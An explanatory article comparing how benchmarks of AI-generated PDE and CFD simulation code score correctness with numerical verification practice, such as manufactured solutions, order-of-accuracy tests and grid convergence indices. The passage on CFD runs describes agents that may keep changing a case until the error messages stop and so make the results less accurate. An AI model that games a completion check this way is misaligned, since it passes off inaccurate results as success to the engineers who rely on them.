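# How benchmarks of AI-written simulation code check correctness, compared with verification practice

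## What do these benchmarks ask of a language model, and what would make a simulation correct?

A computer simulation predicts how a physical system behaves by solving the equations that govern it. Engineers run simulations to find the drag on a car, the stress in a beam or the temperature inside a smartphone, often before the object is built. Setting one up takes knowledge of physics, numerical mathematics and particular software. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how much of this work can be done by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their test sets, or benchmarks, pair each task with an automatic rule for scoring the generated program.

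Scoring is the hard part of benchmarking simulation code because a simulation's output is approximate, while an ordinary programming exercise usually has one right output. A program can also run without an error message and still produce a smooth, plausible, but wrong picture of a flow. Computational scientists had procedures for judging simulations long before language models existed. Benchmark designers use some of these procedures and replace others with checks that take less work.

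### Equations, grids and algebra

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates the rates at which a quantity changes in space and time. The unknown is a field u(x, t), such as the temperature at every point x of a metal plate at every moment t. In their survey *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows*, Wan, Zhang and Sun (2026) write the general case as F(x, t; u, ∂u/∂t, ∇u, …; λ) = 0, where ∇u collects the rates of change in space and λ stands for parameters such as viscosity. The equation alone has many solutions. An initial condition (the state at the start) and boundary conditions (the behaviour at the edges) normally narrow them to one.

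For most practical problems nobody can write that solution as a formula, so a program computes approximate values at finitely many points. A heated rod is small enough to follow by hand. It has length 1, coolers hold both ends at temperature 0, and a heater warms it most strongly in the middle. In convenient units the steady temperature obeys

−u″ = π² sin(πx),

where u″ is the second derivative of u along the rod. (With one dimension and no time the equation is no longer strictly "partial", but nothing below depends on that.) This heating pattern has a formula solution, u = sin(πx), so the true temperature at the middle is exactly 1.

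The finite difference method lays grid points along the rod at spacing h and replaces each derivative by a difference between neighbouring values. The differential equation then becomes one algebraic equation per interior point:

(−uᵢ₋₁ + 2uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁)/h² = π² sin(πxᵢ).

With h = 1/4, there are three equations in three unknowns, and solving them gives a value of 1.053 at the middle of the rod. With h = 1/8, the value is 1.013. The difference between the exact solution of the differential equation and the solution on a finite grid is called the discretization error. Here it is 5.3% for h = 1/4 and 1.3% for h = 1/8.

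The finite volume method divides the domain into cells and applies a conservation law to each. In a steady state, the flow out through a cell's faces minus the flow in equals what the sources inside the cell produce. Whatever leaves one cell through a shared face enters the next, so nothing gets lost between cells even on a coarse grid. This is one reason the method is popular in fluid dynamics.

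The finite element method cuts the domain into small pieces (elements) joined at nodes, and assumes a simple shape for the unknown on each piece, such as a straight line between two nodal values. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps. The analyst first rewrites the equation in "weak form", which requires it to hold in a set of weighted averages instead of at every point. The program evaluates the integrals element by element and adds the small element matrices into one large system. On the evenly spaced rod, with the simplest choices, all three methods give the same left-hand side up to a constant factor. They differ on irregular shapes and unstructured meshes.

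Realistic problems lead to thousands or millions of algebraic equations. Programs often solve these iteratively, starting from a guess and improving it until the remaining mismatch is small.

### Three kinds of task

The first kind of task is to write a solver function. Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025), in *CodePDE*, give the model a description of a PDE and an empty Python function to fill in. One of their examples is the Burgers equation,

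∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²,

a simple model of a fluid whose velocity u carries itself along while the viscosity ν smooths it out. The boundary is periodic, so whatever leaves at one end re-enters at the other. The function receives a batch of initial states, a list of times and a value of ν, and must return u at every grid point for every time on the list. The model chooses the numerical method itself. Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *CFDLLMBench*, a suite for computational fluid dynamics (CFD), include a similar part named CFDCodeBench, with 24 problems that call for complete Python scripts of about 70 lines on average.

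The second kind is finite-element code. In one FEM-Bench task, the model must write code for the 12 × 12 stiffness matrix of a straight beam, the table of numbers that converts displacements and rotations at the beam's two ends into forces and moments. Its bending entries contain terms such as 12EI/L³, where E is the stiffness of the material, L is the length and I is the second moment of area, a measure of how strongly the cross-section resists bending. A beam has two second moments, I_y and I_z, one for each direction of bending. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues also supply a deliberately wrong version of the matrix that swaps the two. The swapped matrix is still symmetric and still gives zero force when the beam moves without deforming, because it is in effect the correct matrix for the same beam turned on its side. For the beam in one of their tests (I_y = 0.04, I_z = 0.06, a load of 100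 newtons at the tip), the sideways deflection should be 0.032 mm, but the swapped version gives 0.021 mm. A test on a square beam would miss the mistake, because the two second moments are equal.

*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) sets finite-element tasks at a larger scale. The model gets the specification of a PDE and must write a complete solver in one of three professional finite-element libraries, DOLFINx, Firedrake or deal.II. It may choose the mesh and settings, as long as the solver returns values on a prescribed grid.

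In the third kind of task, the solver already exists and the model sets it up. OpenFOAM is a free CFD package that mainly uses finite volumes. A user describes a case in a folder of text files covering the mesh, fluid properties, boundary conditions and solver settings. Somasekharan and colleagues say a typical case in FoamBench, the OpenFOAM part of their suite, has six or seven files and 300 to 600 lines. One of the harder cases is a flow past two square obstacles. The prompt gives the obstacles' positions and sizes, and the model has to create the geometry and a valid mesh from them before the flow calculation can start. One agent they tested built the wrong geometry.

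*EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExtFoamBench, a benchmark that extends such tasks to longer workflows. In one, the model must run the same gas-flow problem at three grid resolutions and line up the resulting profiles for comparison. *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) sets up a comparable exercise in COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial finite-element package. The model writes a sequence of Java calls that build the geometry, materials, physics and mesh, and the run must end by exporting one number.

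In the first two kinds of task, the language model writes some or all of the numerical method, and any line of it may be wrong. In the third, OpenFOAM or COMSOL supplies the method, and mistakes are more likely in the mesh, the boundary conditions and the choice of physical model.

### How a simulation goes wrong

The rod can show five different faults, each of which leaves a program that runs to the end.

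Suppose a coding mistake multiplies the heating term by one half. The computed value at the middle of the rod is then 0.527 with h = 1/4 and 0.506 with h = 1/8, and with further refinement it converges to 0.5, which is wrong.

*Too coarse a grid* caused the error in the earlier result of 1.053. The program has no mistake in it, and a finer grid brings the answer as close to 1 as computing time allows.

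*An unconverged iteration.* Each sweep of the Jacobi iteration, a simple scheme, recomputes every grid value from its two neighbours. With h = 1/4 and a starting guess of zero, the middle value reaches 0.790 after four sweeps, three quarters of the way to its converged value of 1.053. After nine sweeps it is 1.006, which is closer to the exact answer than the converged value is, because the iteration error and the discretization error have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Anyone who judged this run only by its distance from the exact answer would wrongly conclude that stopping early made the method more accurate.

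*Wrong boundary data.* If the setup holds the right-hand end at 0.2 instead of 0, the exact solution of the altered problem is 1.1 at the middle. Finer grids and more sweeps bring the computed value closer to 1.1, so they don't correct the error.

The equation can be the *wrong physical model*. If the real rod also loses heat through its sides, at a rate equal to its temperature, the right equation is −u″ + u = π² sin(πx), and the temperature at the middle of the rod is 0.908. A correct solution of the original equation still gives 1.

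Full-scale simulations have the same faults. Yin and colleagues warn that an OpenFOAM solver may finish normally and show every sign of convergence even when the case has unsuitable physical models, boundaries or numerical settings. *PDEAgent-Bench* adds a different kind of fault, in which a program runs but needs more time or memory than is practical, though its answer may be correct.

Computational scientists divide the work of finding these faults into three activities.

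**Code verification** means showing that a program solves its stated equations correctly, usually by comparing its results with an exact solution and measuring how the error shrinks on finer grids. It addresses coding mistakes such as the stray factor in the rod example, which would leave an error of about 0.5 on every grid, while a correct program's error would fall towards zero as the grid became finer.

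**Solution verification** estimates the numerical error in a particular simulation whose exact answer is unknown, including error from coarse grids and unconverged iterations. It assumes that the program is correct. For the halved rod, a careful estimate would give a small error even though the answer, 0.5, is wrong.

**Validation** means comparing simulation results with measurements to judge whether the equations describe the real system well enough for a stated use. The missing heat loss would show up in this comparison.

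Wrong boundary data doesn't fit neatly into this division. Code verification can catch a program that mishandles a correctly entered condition. But if the user entered 0.2 instead of 0, the program correctly solves the wrong problem, and finding the error requires comparing the setup with the original request or the result with a measurement. This gap matters for language models because a large part of the OpenFOAM and COMSOL tasks is turning a written request into settings.

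### What decides the score

Shi and Zhang (2026) compared LLM systems for computer-aided engineering (CAE) in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* They object that most benchmarks in their field check only whether the generated code runs. Four of the six benchmarks they used counted a case as solved once the run met a convergence or exit criterion, without comparing the computed fields. The benchmarks in the following table all require more than that.

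| Benchmark | What the model generates | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| CodePDE, Li and colleagues | A Python solver function for a given PDE | Error relative to a reference solution; a convergence test and run time as further measures |
| *PDEAgent-Bench* | A complete solver in a finite-element library | Execution, then error relative to a reference solution, then run time |
| FEM-Bench, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues | A Python function for a mechanics task; separately, tests for such a function | For functions, agreement with a reference program's output; for tests, accepting the correct program and rejecting deliberately wrong ones |
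| CFDLLMBench, Somasekharan and colleagues | Python scripts (CFDCodeBench); OpenFOAM input files (FoamBench) | Execution and error relative to a reference solution; for the scripts, also a fall in error on refinement |
| FEABench, Mudur and colleagues | COMSOL commands | Distance of one computed number from a target value; partial measures for incomplete attempts |
| ExtFoamBench, Yin and colleagues | OpenFOAM cases with the runs and post-processing they need | Execution, numerical soundness and the quantity of interest (the result the simulation is run to obtain), all three together |

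In the first four rows, the standard for correctness is a formula or another computation. A perfect score there does not validate the simulation against the real system, which is reasonable as long as the task prescribes the equations.

Wan and colleagues divide the use of language models on PDEs into discovery (finding the equations), solving (computing the field) and optimization (choosing a design or a control). Everything in the table belongs to solving. They judge that benchmarks for this stage cover execution, accuracy, convergence, efficiency and code verification, but that these aspects are "still largely assessed separately". They know of no benchmark that follows a model from the choice of method through implementation, diagnosis and correction to a final numerical check.

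The table only partly supports them, because several benchmarks combine some of these aspects. CFDCodeBench counts a program as a success only if it runs, converges and is accurate. PDEAgent-Bench requires execution, accuracy and an acceptable run time, and ExtFoamBench requires all three of its conditions at once. No benchmark in the table combines all five aspects in one score. The survey also uses "code verification" more loosely than the definition above. It means the FEM-Bench exercise in which the model writes tests, and such a test may be a symmetry check or a comparison with a textbook formula, with no grid refinement.

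Some systems that generate solvers follow established verification practice more closely than the benchmarks do. Wan and colleagues describe an agent that derives specialized solvers from a worked example, constructs problems with known exact solutions, and runs convergence studies on its own output.

A score based on stored answers is unreliable if the answers or tolerances are wrong. An audit of SciCode, a benchmark of research-level scientific programming that includes several PDE problems, found 192 defects that could cause a correct solution to be rejected, across 58 of the 64 problems that the auditors kept in the corrected release.

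## How do numerical analysts show that a solver is correct?

Numerical analysts verify a solver by refining the grid and checking whether the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. Oberkampf and Trucano, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, say verification and validation have made simulations more credible in fields such as nuclear reactor safety and underground waste storage, where a wrong answer can have serious consequences.

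Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (2004) ranks four checks of a code from weakest to strongest, following Knupp and Salari's textbook *Verification of Computer Codes in Computational Science and Engineering* (2003). The weakest is an expert's opinion that the output looks right. The next measures the error against an exact or highly accurate solution, but someone still has to decide how small an error is acceptable. A convergence test checks whether that error shrinks as the grid becomes finer, and an order-of-accuracy test checks whether it shrinks at the expected rate. Roy recommends the order-of-accuracy test as the condition for accepting a code because it is the hardest to pass and so the most sensitive to coding mistakes.

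Comparing one code's results with another's is less rigorous. The other code may be wrong too, and Roy points out that new codes often borrow from older ones, so both can share a fault. Nalu's *Introduction*, part of the flow solver's manual, adds that the other code's results contain their own discretization and iteration errors.

### Formal and observed order

The formal order of a method comes from algebra. For the central difference used on the heated rod, a Taylor series (an expansion of u around the point x in powers of h) gives

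(u(x−h) − 2u(x) + u(x+h))/h² = u″(x) + (h²/12) u⁗(x) + …,

where u⁗ is the fourth derivative. Everything after u″ is the truncation error, the amount by which the difference formula departs from the derivative. Its leading term contains h², so the formal order is 2, and halving the spacing should divide the error by about four.

Different parts of a method can have different orders. Roy gives the example of a simple scheme for the heat equation whose truncation error has one term proportional to the time step and another proportional to the square of the grid spacing. Repeatedly halving both eventually cuts the error only by half each time, because the time-step term shrinks more slowly and comes to dominate. Dividing the time step by four each time the spacing is halved makes the error fall by a factor of four. For finite elements, analysts get the formal order from interpolation theory,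 which bounds how closely the simple functions used on each element can approximate a smooth function.

The observed order comes from running the program. If the error is close to C·hᵖ for some constant C, then errors on two grids are enough to find p:

p = log(e_coarse / e_fine) / log(r),

where r is the coarse spacing divided by the fine spacing. The formula holds only in what analysts call the asymptotic range, where h is small enough for the leading term to outweigh the rest.

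Iteration error can distort the measured order of accuracy. Suppose the discretization error is 0.206% on one grid and 0.051% on a grid twice as fine, but the iteration on the fine grid stops early, leaving an iteration error that cancels 0.030 percentage points of the discretization error. The error on the fine grid then appears to be 0.021%, and the formula gives an order of about 3.3 for a second-order method. Roy advises keeping iteration and round-off error at least 100 times smaller than the discretization error.

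### A correct solver and one with a 1% fault

The heated rod, −u″ = π² sin(πx) with exact solution u = sin(πx), shows how the checks differ in practice. A trigonometric identity makes it possible to solve the finite-difference equations by hand. Since

2 sin(πx) − sin(π(x−h)) − sin(π(x+h)) = 4 sin²(πh/2) sin(πx),

the computed solution is the exact one multiplied by a single number,

K(h) = (πh/2)² / sin²(πh/2).

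For h = 1/10, πh/2 is 0.15708 and its sine is 0.15643, which gives K = 1.00827. The computed temperatures are therefore 0.83% too high at every grid point, so the relative error is the same at the middle as over the whole rod.

Suppose a programmer mistypes a coefficient, so the program solves −1.01u″ = π² sin(πx). Every value it computes is then the correct solver's value divided by 1.01.

| Spacing h | Correct solver, value at the middle | Error | Faulty solver, value at the middle | Error |
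|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.00827 | +0.83% | 0.99828 | −0.17% |
| 1/20 | 1.00206 | +0.21% | 0.99214 | −0.79% |
| 1/40 | 1.00051 | +0.05% | 0.99061 | −0.94% |
| Limit as h shrinks | 1 | 0 | 0.99010 | −0.99% |

With more digits, the correct solver's errors are 0.82654%, 0.20587% and 0.05142%. The first pair gives an observed order of log(4.015)/log 2 = 2.005, and the second pair gives log(4.004)/log 2 = 2.001. Both agree with the formal order.

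On the coarsest grid, the faulty solver is about five times as accurate as the correct one. Its coding error lowers the temperature by 1% while the coarse grid raises it by 0.8%, so the two errors nearly cancel. A benchmark that ran both programs at h = 1/10 and allowed an error of 0.5% would accept the faulty solver and reject the correct one. If it allowed 1%, it would accept both on all three grids.

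Refinement removes the cancellation, so the faulty solver's error grows from 0.17% to 0.79% to 0.94%. The formula for the observed order gives −2.2 and then −0.26. Because the error approaches 0.99% rather than zero, the observed order tends to 0.

All of this depends on knowing the exact solution. A self-convergence test measures only how much the computed values change between grids. For the faulty solver, the changes at the middle of the rod are 0.006145 and 0.001529. Their ratio is 4.019, which corresponds to an order of 2.007. For the correct solver, the changes are 0.006207 and 0.001545, and the ratio is again 4.019 because the factor 1/1.01 cancels. No choice of grids would separate the two programs this way, because the faulty solver converges properly, at second order, to the solution of a different equation.

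A different mistake shows why the order test is stricter than a convergence test. Suppose the left end of the rod is insulated, so that u′ = 0 there, and the heating is chosen to make u = cos(πx/2) the exact solution. A programmer might impose the insulation by copying the first interior value to the end point, which is only a first-order approximation. The errors at the insulated end are 12.1%, 6.1% and 3.1% on the same three grids, so the solution converges to the right answer and the program passes a convergence test. But the observed order is 0.99, while the formal order of the interior scheme is 2, so it fails the order test. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, reports that analysts who distrust the order test usually initially think it is too insensitive, and later complain that it is too sensitive because a first-order formula at a single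 boundary point can lower the order of the whole solution.

### Manufacturing an exact solution

Most equations of practical interest have few known exact solutions, and those tend to be special cases in which some terms vanish. In Couette flow, a fluid moves between two parallel plates, one of which slides. The velocity changes linearly across the gap, so its second derivative is zero and the viscous term vanishes. A program with a mistake in that term could still reproduce Couette flow perfectly. Roache says that some early accuracy claims for commercial fluid-dynamics codes were misleading because they relied on flows of this kind, in which the advection terms (those that describe the fluid carrying itself along) also vanish.

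With the method of manufactured solutions, the tester avoids the shortage by choosing a function first and then altering the problem so that the function solves it exactly. In the rod example, the chosen function was u = sin(πx), and the heating was set to −u″ = π² sin(πx).

Roache's own example is the Burgers equation, the fluid model that one of CodePDE's tasks uses. Written with every term on the left, it is

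u_t + u·u_x − ν u_xx = 0,

where the subscripts stand for derivatives in time and space. As the solution he picks U = A + sin(x − Ct), a wave on top of a constant. U doesn't satisfy the equation. Putting it into the left-hand side leaves a remainder,

Q = −C cos(x − Ct) + (A + sin(x − Ct)) cos(x − Ct) + ν sin(x − Ct),

with one part from each term of the equation. The tester adds Q to the right-hand side as a source. The exact solution of the new equation is then U, and the tester can measure the program's error at every grid point and time.

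The initial state is U at t = 0, and the boundary values are U at the two ends. NETL's *MMS Procedure Overview*, from a US energy laboratory that develops flow software, warns that a "fixed" boundary value can vary with time because U does. The same U can test several kinds of boundary condition, since a tester can use it to compute the value at an end, the slope, or a combination of the two, and then prescribe the result. For periodic boundaries like CodePDE's, U has to be periodic over the domain.

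The chosen function need not describe a flow that could exist, because the test concerns only the mathematics. Roache thinks unrealistic functions are often better, because in a realistic flow some terms can be thousands of times smaller than others, and a mistake in a small term barely shows. Roy recommends smooth functions built from sines and exponentials, chosen so that no derivative vanishes and no term dominates. The function still has to give values the program can use. For example, if the program takes the square root of the temperature, the chosen temperature must stay positive.

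A careless choice of solution leaves part of the program untested. Roache gives the example of a solution that is a sum of separate functions of t, x and y. Its mixed derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y is zero everywhere, however complicated those functions are, so any mistake in a mixed-derivative term goes unnoticed.

Roy describes applying the full procedure to the Euler equations, which govern flow without friction. He and his colleagues chose sine and cosine patterns for density, velocity and pressure, derived the source terms, and ran two flow codes, Premo and Wind, on five grids from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. They measured the error in density over the whole grid. Both codes had a formal order of 2, and the errors fell at about that rate as the grids were refined. Roy considers the codes verified for the options used in those runs, but adds that a more general test would need stretched and skewed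 grids as well as rectangular ones.

Some development teams routinely test their code with the method of manufactured solutions. According to PyLith's *Method of Manufactured Solutions*, the developers of that finite-element code use it to check the order of accuracy and more basic properties, such as whether the chosen elements represent the solution properly.

When the observed order differs from the formal order, the cause may be a wrong expectation rather than a coding mistake. Roache describes how Pautz applied the method to a radiation transport code in 2001. The tests exposed mistakes in the input routines and in the treatment of some boundary data. They also showed second-order convergence for some error measures. A one-dimensional analysis had led people to expect third order for these measures, but that expectation was wrong. Roache thinks such a code is still usable and that its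 developers should claim the order they observed.

### Salari and Knupp's blind trials

Salari and Knupp's *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a Sandia report from 2000, describes a blind experiment to find out how many coding mistakes the order test catches. Salari had written and verified a code for the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of viscous flow, with options for compressible, incompressible and time-dependent problems. Knupp planted mistakes in it. Salari then tested each altered version with manufactured solutions, without knowing what Knupp had done.

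Roache reports that one of the 21 cases was a placebo with no mistake in it, and that several involved something other than the solution algorithm, such as a wrong time step or an error in post-processing. The tests detected all ten mistakes that affected the accuracy of the solution, along with several less serious ones. Several others went undetected, which Roache says was expected. He calls them formal mistakes, which do not change the order of convergence.

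Catching all ten planted mistakes is a strong result for one code, but the sample is small. Even if the mistakes had been a random sample of the ones programmers make, a method that catches only 74% of them would have about a 5% chance of catching all ten. The sample was not random, since one expert chose the mistakes, and the person looking for them had written the code and knew it better than any outside tester would. Salari and Knupp claim more generally that the procedure can identify any mistake that affects the order of accuracy. That is close to true by definition, provided that the tests exercise the faulty line and the grids are fine enough.

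Several kinds of fault lie outside the claim:

- *Slow but correct code.* A mistake in an iterative routine may double the number of sweeps and leave the final answer unchanged. Roache doesn't regard this as a matter for code verification at all. A user who pays for computing time may disagree.
- *Fragile code.* Roy notes that manufactured solutions generally don't show whether a program will crash on a harder problem.
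- *Terms and options the chosen solution doesn't reach.* In an earlier article, Roache imagined a hidden limit on a parameter that the grid tests happened not to hit. If a program caps all velocities at 10, a test with velocities near 1 will never reveal the cap.
- *Approximations that don't depend on the grid.* To simulate flow past a wing, the user has to cut off the surrounding air at some distance. The resulting error stays the same however fine the grid becomes, and only moving the boundary shows its size.

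### When nobody knows the exact answer

In solution verification there is no exact solution to compare with. The usual approach goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson. In 1910 he published stresses in a masonry dam, which he had calculated by hand on two grids and combined into a better estimate.

His reasoning was simple. If the error is C·hᵖ, two runs give two equations with two unknowns, the constant C and the exact answer. Solving them gives

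f_exact ≈ f_fine + (f_fine − f_coarse)/(rᵖ − 1).

For the correct rod solver, with h = 1/20 and h = 1/40, this is 1.000514 − 0.001545/3 = 0.999999. The remaining error is less than one part in a million, from two runs with errors of 0.2% and 0.05%. The formula assumes that the solution is smooth, that both grids are in the asymptotic range, and that the tester knows p. Three runs with a constant r make it possible to measure p as well:

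p = log((f_coarse − f_medium)/(f_medium − f_fine)) / log(r).

This is the same calculation as the self-convergence test on the rod.

Engineers often report the difference between two grids as if it were the error. Roy shows how misleading this is. If two results differ by 5%, the estimated error of the finer one is 0.71% for a third-order method with r = 2. For a first-order method with r = 1.5 it is 9.1%. To make reports comparable, Roache proposed the grid convergence index (GCI) in 1994:

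GCI = F_s/(rᵖ − 1) · |f_coarse − f_fine| / |f_fine|.

The factor F_s is a safety margin. With F_s = 1, the index is about the same size as Richardson's error estimate, and the true error is as likely to be above it as below. Roache recommends F_s = 3 when there are only two grids and the user must assume p. With three grids and an observed order that matches the formal one, he recommends 1.25. Roy cites two studies that tested the smaller factor on a range of fluid-flow problems. The first used at least sixteen grids per case and found that the factor worked well on the finer grids. The second used four to seven and also found that it worked well. When Roy wrote, researchers still disagreed about what factor would guarantee 95% confidence.

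One of Roy's examples calculates the heat reaching the surface of a sharp cone as air flows over it at eight times the speed of sound. Over the front part of the cone, the estimated error was as high as 8% on the coarsest of three grids and about 0.5% on the finest. The errors fell by close to a factor of four each time the grid spacing was halved, as they should for a second-order method, except around the point where the user had told the program to switch from smooth to turbulent flow.

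For the correct rod solver at h = 1/40, with F_s = 1.25, the index is

(1.25/3) × 0.001545/1.000514 = 0.00064,

or 0.064%. The true error is 0.051%, inside the band. The faulty solver has exactly the same index, 0.064%, because the factor 1/1.01 cancels again, and its true error of 0.94% is about fifteen times larger. Richardson extrapolation makes matters no better, since it converges on 0.9901 with great precision. Roy insists for this reason that code verification must come first.

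### The patch test

Finite-element developers have their own check, the patch test, which is quicker than the order test because it needs only one mesh. The engineer Bruce Irons devised it in the 1960s. Developers take a small patch of irregular elements with at least one interior node. They impose values from a linear function, which the simplest elements should represent exactly, on the outer nodes. The program must then return the same linear function at the interior nodes, up to round-off, and the same slope in every element. In solid mechanics, the slope corresponds to a constant strain.

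On the rod, a patch can consist of two elements with nodes at 0, 0.3 and 1. With no heating and end temperatures of 0 and 1, the exact solution is u = x, so the middle node should be at 0.3. The finite-element equation there requires equal heat flow on both sides,

(u − 0)/0.3 = (1 − u)/0.7,

which gives u = 0.3. A program that wrongly treats the two elements as equally long gives 0.5. On a mesh of equal elements the same mistake would be invisible, which is why the patch has to be irregular.

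The solver with the coefficient 1.01 returns 0.3 and passes because, with no heating, −1.01u″ = 0 has the same solutions as −u″ = 0. The tester would notice the fault only by also checking the heat flow, which comes out as 1.01 instead of 1. Even a complete patch test gives little evidence of how the program handles sources, curved solutions or changes in time, so developers use it alongside an order test.

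### Comparison with experiment

For validation, engineers compare a simulation with a measurement, and they need to know how uncertain both numbers are.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a standard for doing this in fluid dynamics and heat transfer, V&V 20, which it issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2021. (A separate standard, V&V 10, covers solid mechanics; ASME revised it in 2019.) V&V 20 starts from the comparison error E = S − D, the simulated value minus the measured one. It then combines the uncertainties from the numerical solution, the input data and the experiment:

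u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

The error of the physical model probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val.

The rod that loses heat through its sides has a true temperature of 0.908 at the middle. A verified solver without the heat-loss term gives 1.000. If the thermometer is accurate to within 0.02 and the other uncertainties are negligible, the difference E is 0.092 and the model error lies between 0.072 and 0.112, so the model is clearly missing something. A thermometer accurate only to within 0.1 could not establish that. The numerical uncertainty in the formula comes from solution verification, often from a grid convergence index, so a comparison made on a single grid lacks this term.

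A faulty solver can also agree with a measurement by accident. Roache describes a developer who claims to have validated a model when the code contains an unknown error, so the experiment has supported the model plus the error. Suppose the real rod loses a little heat, so that its equation is −u″ + 0.0987u = π² sin(πx) and its temperature at the middle is 0.9901. The faulty solver, which has no heat-loss term and a coefficient that is 1% wrong, also converges to 0.9901. A developer who looked only at this experiment would conclude that the model without heat loss was excellent. If the heater is instead four times as strong and follows sin(2πx), which has two humps of opposite sign, the real rod peaks at 0.9975 and the faulty solver still converges to 0.9901. Another team that programmed the same model correctly would get 1 in both experiments and could not reproduce the agreement in the first.

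### What the practice costs, and where it is hard to apply

The order test requires access to the program. The tester has to add source terms and often new boundary conditions, and must derive the source terms separately for each option that changes the equations. For realistic equations the source terms run to many lines, so testers generate them with computer algebra, which can introduce errors of its own. In one study that Roache describes, the algebra software wrote its constants in single precision and corrupted the first round of tests.

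Rider, a reviewer whom Roache quotes, says that the method of manufactured solutions puts a large burden on development teams and that the source terms are difficult and prone to error. Roache accepts that there is a burden but replies that the alternative can be more work. If a code has 100 combinations of options, and each needs ten simple textbook problems to cover all its terms, the team must run 1,000 grid studies. Using one manufactured solution per combination reduces the number to 100.

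Refining the grid also takes more computing time. In three dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by eight, and halving the time step too makes a run take roughly sixteen times as long. Roy says that on simple grids a refinement factor as small as 1.1 can be enough. In *Code Verification Using the Residual Formulation of the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Burg avoids much of the computation by examining only the equation residual, so the tester never has to compute a converged solution.

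Many users benefit from the work of verifying an established code. Roy notes that code verification generally needs to be done only once for a given set of options, while solution verification has to be repeated for each substantially different simulation. When a language model writes a new solver for every task, each solver needs its own code verification. The programs are short and the test problems small, so the extra runs may take only seconds. The interface is a more awkward obstacle, because CodePDE's Burgers function has no input for a source term, and a tester would have to change the task before using Roache's example.

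A shock wave is a very sharp jump in pressure and density. In equations without viscosity the jump is a true discontinuity, so the Taylor series used to derive the formal order no longer applies. Roy cites work by Carpenter and Casper which suggests that on fine enough grids such simulations fall to first order, whatever the formal order of the method. An observed order of 1 then doesn't indicate a mistake, and the test is much less able to reveal one. In 2004 Roy called manufactured solutions for discontinuous problems an open research question. By 2019 Roache could cite several approaches. One is to test the shock-handling code separately on an oblique shock with a known solution, and the rest of the code on smooth functions. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the two parts don't affect each other, which an outsider can't check without knowing how the code is built. Another approach,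 by Woods and Starkey, divides the region of integration at the jump.

*Turbulence models.* Most engineering simulations of turbulent flow compute an average flow and add equations for the effect of the eddies. Manufactured solutions are possible in principle, and Roache derives one for a simple turbulence-like term in one dimension. Full models are harder because they involve very different length scales, and a grid fine enough for all of them may require too much computation. Roy warns that outside the asymptotic range, error estimates may be almost random, and no safety factor makes them reliable. The models are also often poorly documented. Roache reports difficulty getting the same results from different codes that supposedly contain the same turbulence model, partly because of coding errors and partly because the published descriptions left out details.

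Users can't read or change the source code of a closed commercial package, but they can still test it with a manufactured solution if it accepts source terms and general boundary conditions as inputs, as many packages do. Roache reports that Roy re-examined the question in 2015 and concluded that users generally cannot assume a commercial, open-source or government code has been verified. Even where a vendor has published tests, Roache advises checking them closely for the combination of options in use. He also warns that the default stopping rules in commercial fluid-dynamics codes are often far too loose, which can lead to a wrong observed order from a correct program. He recommends tightening the rule to see whether the order changes.

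## What does it show when a generated CFD simulation runs to the end?

A completed run shows that the solver read its input files, set up the equations and reached its stopping point without crashing. The execution rate is the share of generated cases that get this far. Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) report that Foam-Agent, a group of cooperating language-model agents that set up OpenFOAM cases from a written request, completed 88.2% of 110 cases. MetaOpenFOAM, an older system of the same kind, completed 55.5%. Both used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

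Getting a case to run takes some knowledge of OpenFOAM, because the input files have to agree with each other. Each field's file needs an entry for every boundary in the mesh, and a turbulence model needs extra fields. If an entry is missing, OpenFOAM stops with an error message. Foam-Agent searches the log for such messages, changes the files and runs the case again, until the log contains no errors or the permitted attempts run out. In tests by Yue and colleagues, this repair step raised the execution rate from about 50% to more than 80%. But it can't repair the many faults that produce no error message.

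### Faults that don't stop a solver

OpenFOAM accepts any legal boundary condition, whether or not the user asked for it. Suppose a pressure gradient G drives a liquid of viscosity μ between two fixed plates a distance H apart. If the liquid sticks to both plates, its mean speed is GH²/(12μ). If the input file has "slip" instead of "noSlip" for one plate, that plate becomes frictionless and the mean speed is GH²/(3μ), four times as high. Both cases run to the end and produce a smooth velocity profile.

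A wrong turbulence model can cause a larger error. Flow in a smooth pipe at a Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous effects) of 100,000 is turbulent, and a standard empirical formula gives a friction factor of about 0.018. The laminar formula, 64/Re, gives 0.00064. A steady simulation with the turbulence model switched off can converge to the laminar solution, which makes its pressure loss about 28 times too small.

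A coarse mesh can help a run finish. Many solvers become unstable when the Courant number, the number of cells the fluid crosses in one time step, is too high, and larger cells lower it. A first-order "upwind" scheme, which takes values from the upstream side, also makes a calculation more stable, but it adds an artificial viscosity of about uΔx/2, where u is the flow speed and Δx is the cell size. For air moving at 1 m/s through 1 cm cells, that is 0.005 m²/s, more than 300 times the real viscosity of air. An agent that keeps changing a case until the error messages stop may therefore get it to finish by making the results less accurate.

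Unconverged iterations are easy to miss because the stopping rule is one of the simulation's settings. Suppose the Jacobi iteration for the heated rod with h = 1/40 starts from zero and stops when no value changes by more than 0.001 in a sweep. It stops after 366 sweeps with a value of 0.677 at the middle of the rod, where the converged value is 1.0005. Each sweep removes only about 0.3% of the remaining error, so the changes can be small while the error is still large.

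Yue and colleagues plotted three cases beside an expert's solutions and found that two of MetaOpenFOAM's runs had produced fields that could be plotted but didn't match the expert's. The result for flow past a wedge had the wrong geometry, and the velocities for flow over a step were too low everywhere. According to *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026), errors such as an obstacle that the mesh doesn't represent properly can go unnoticed and are hard for agents to correct.

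### The case for counting completed runs

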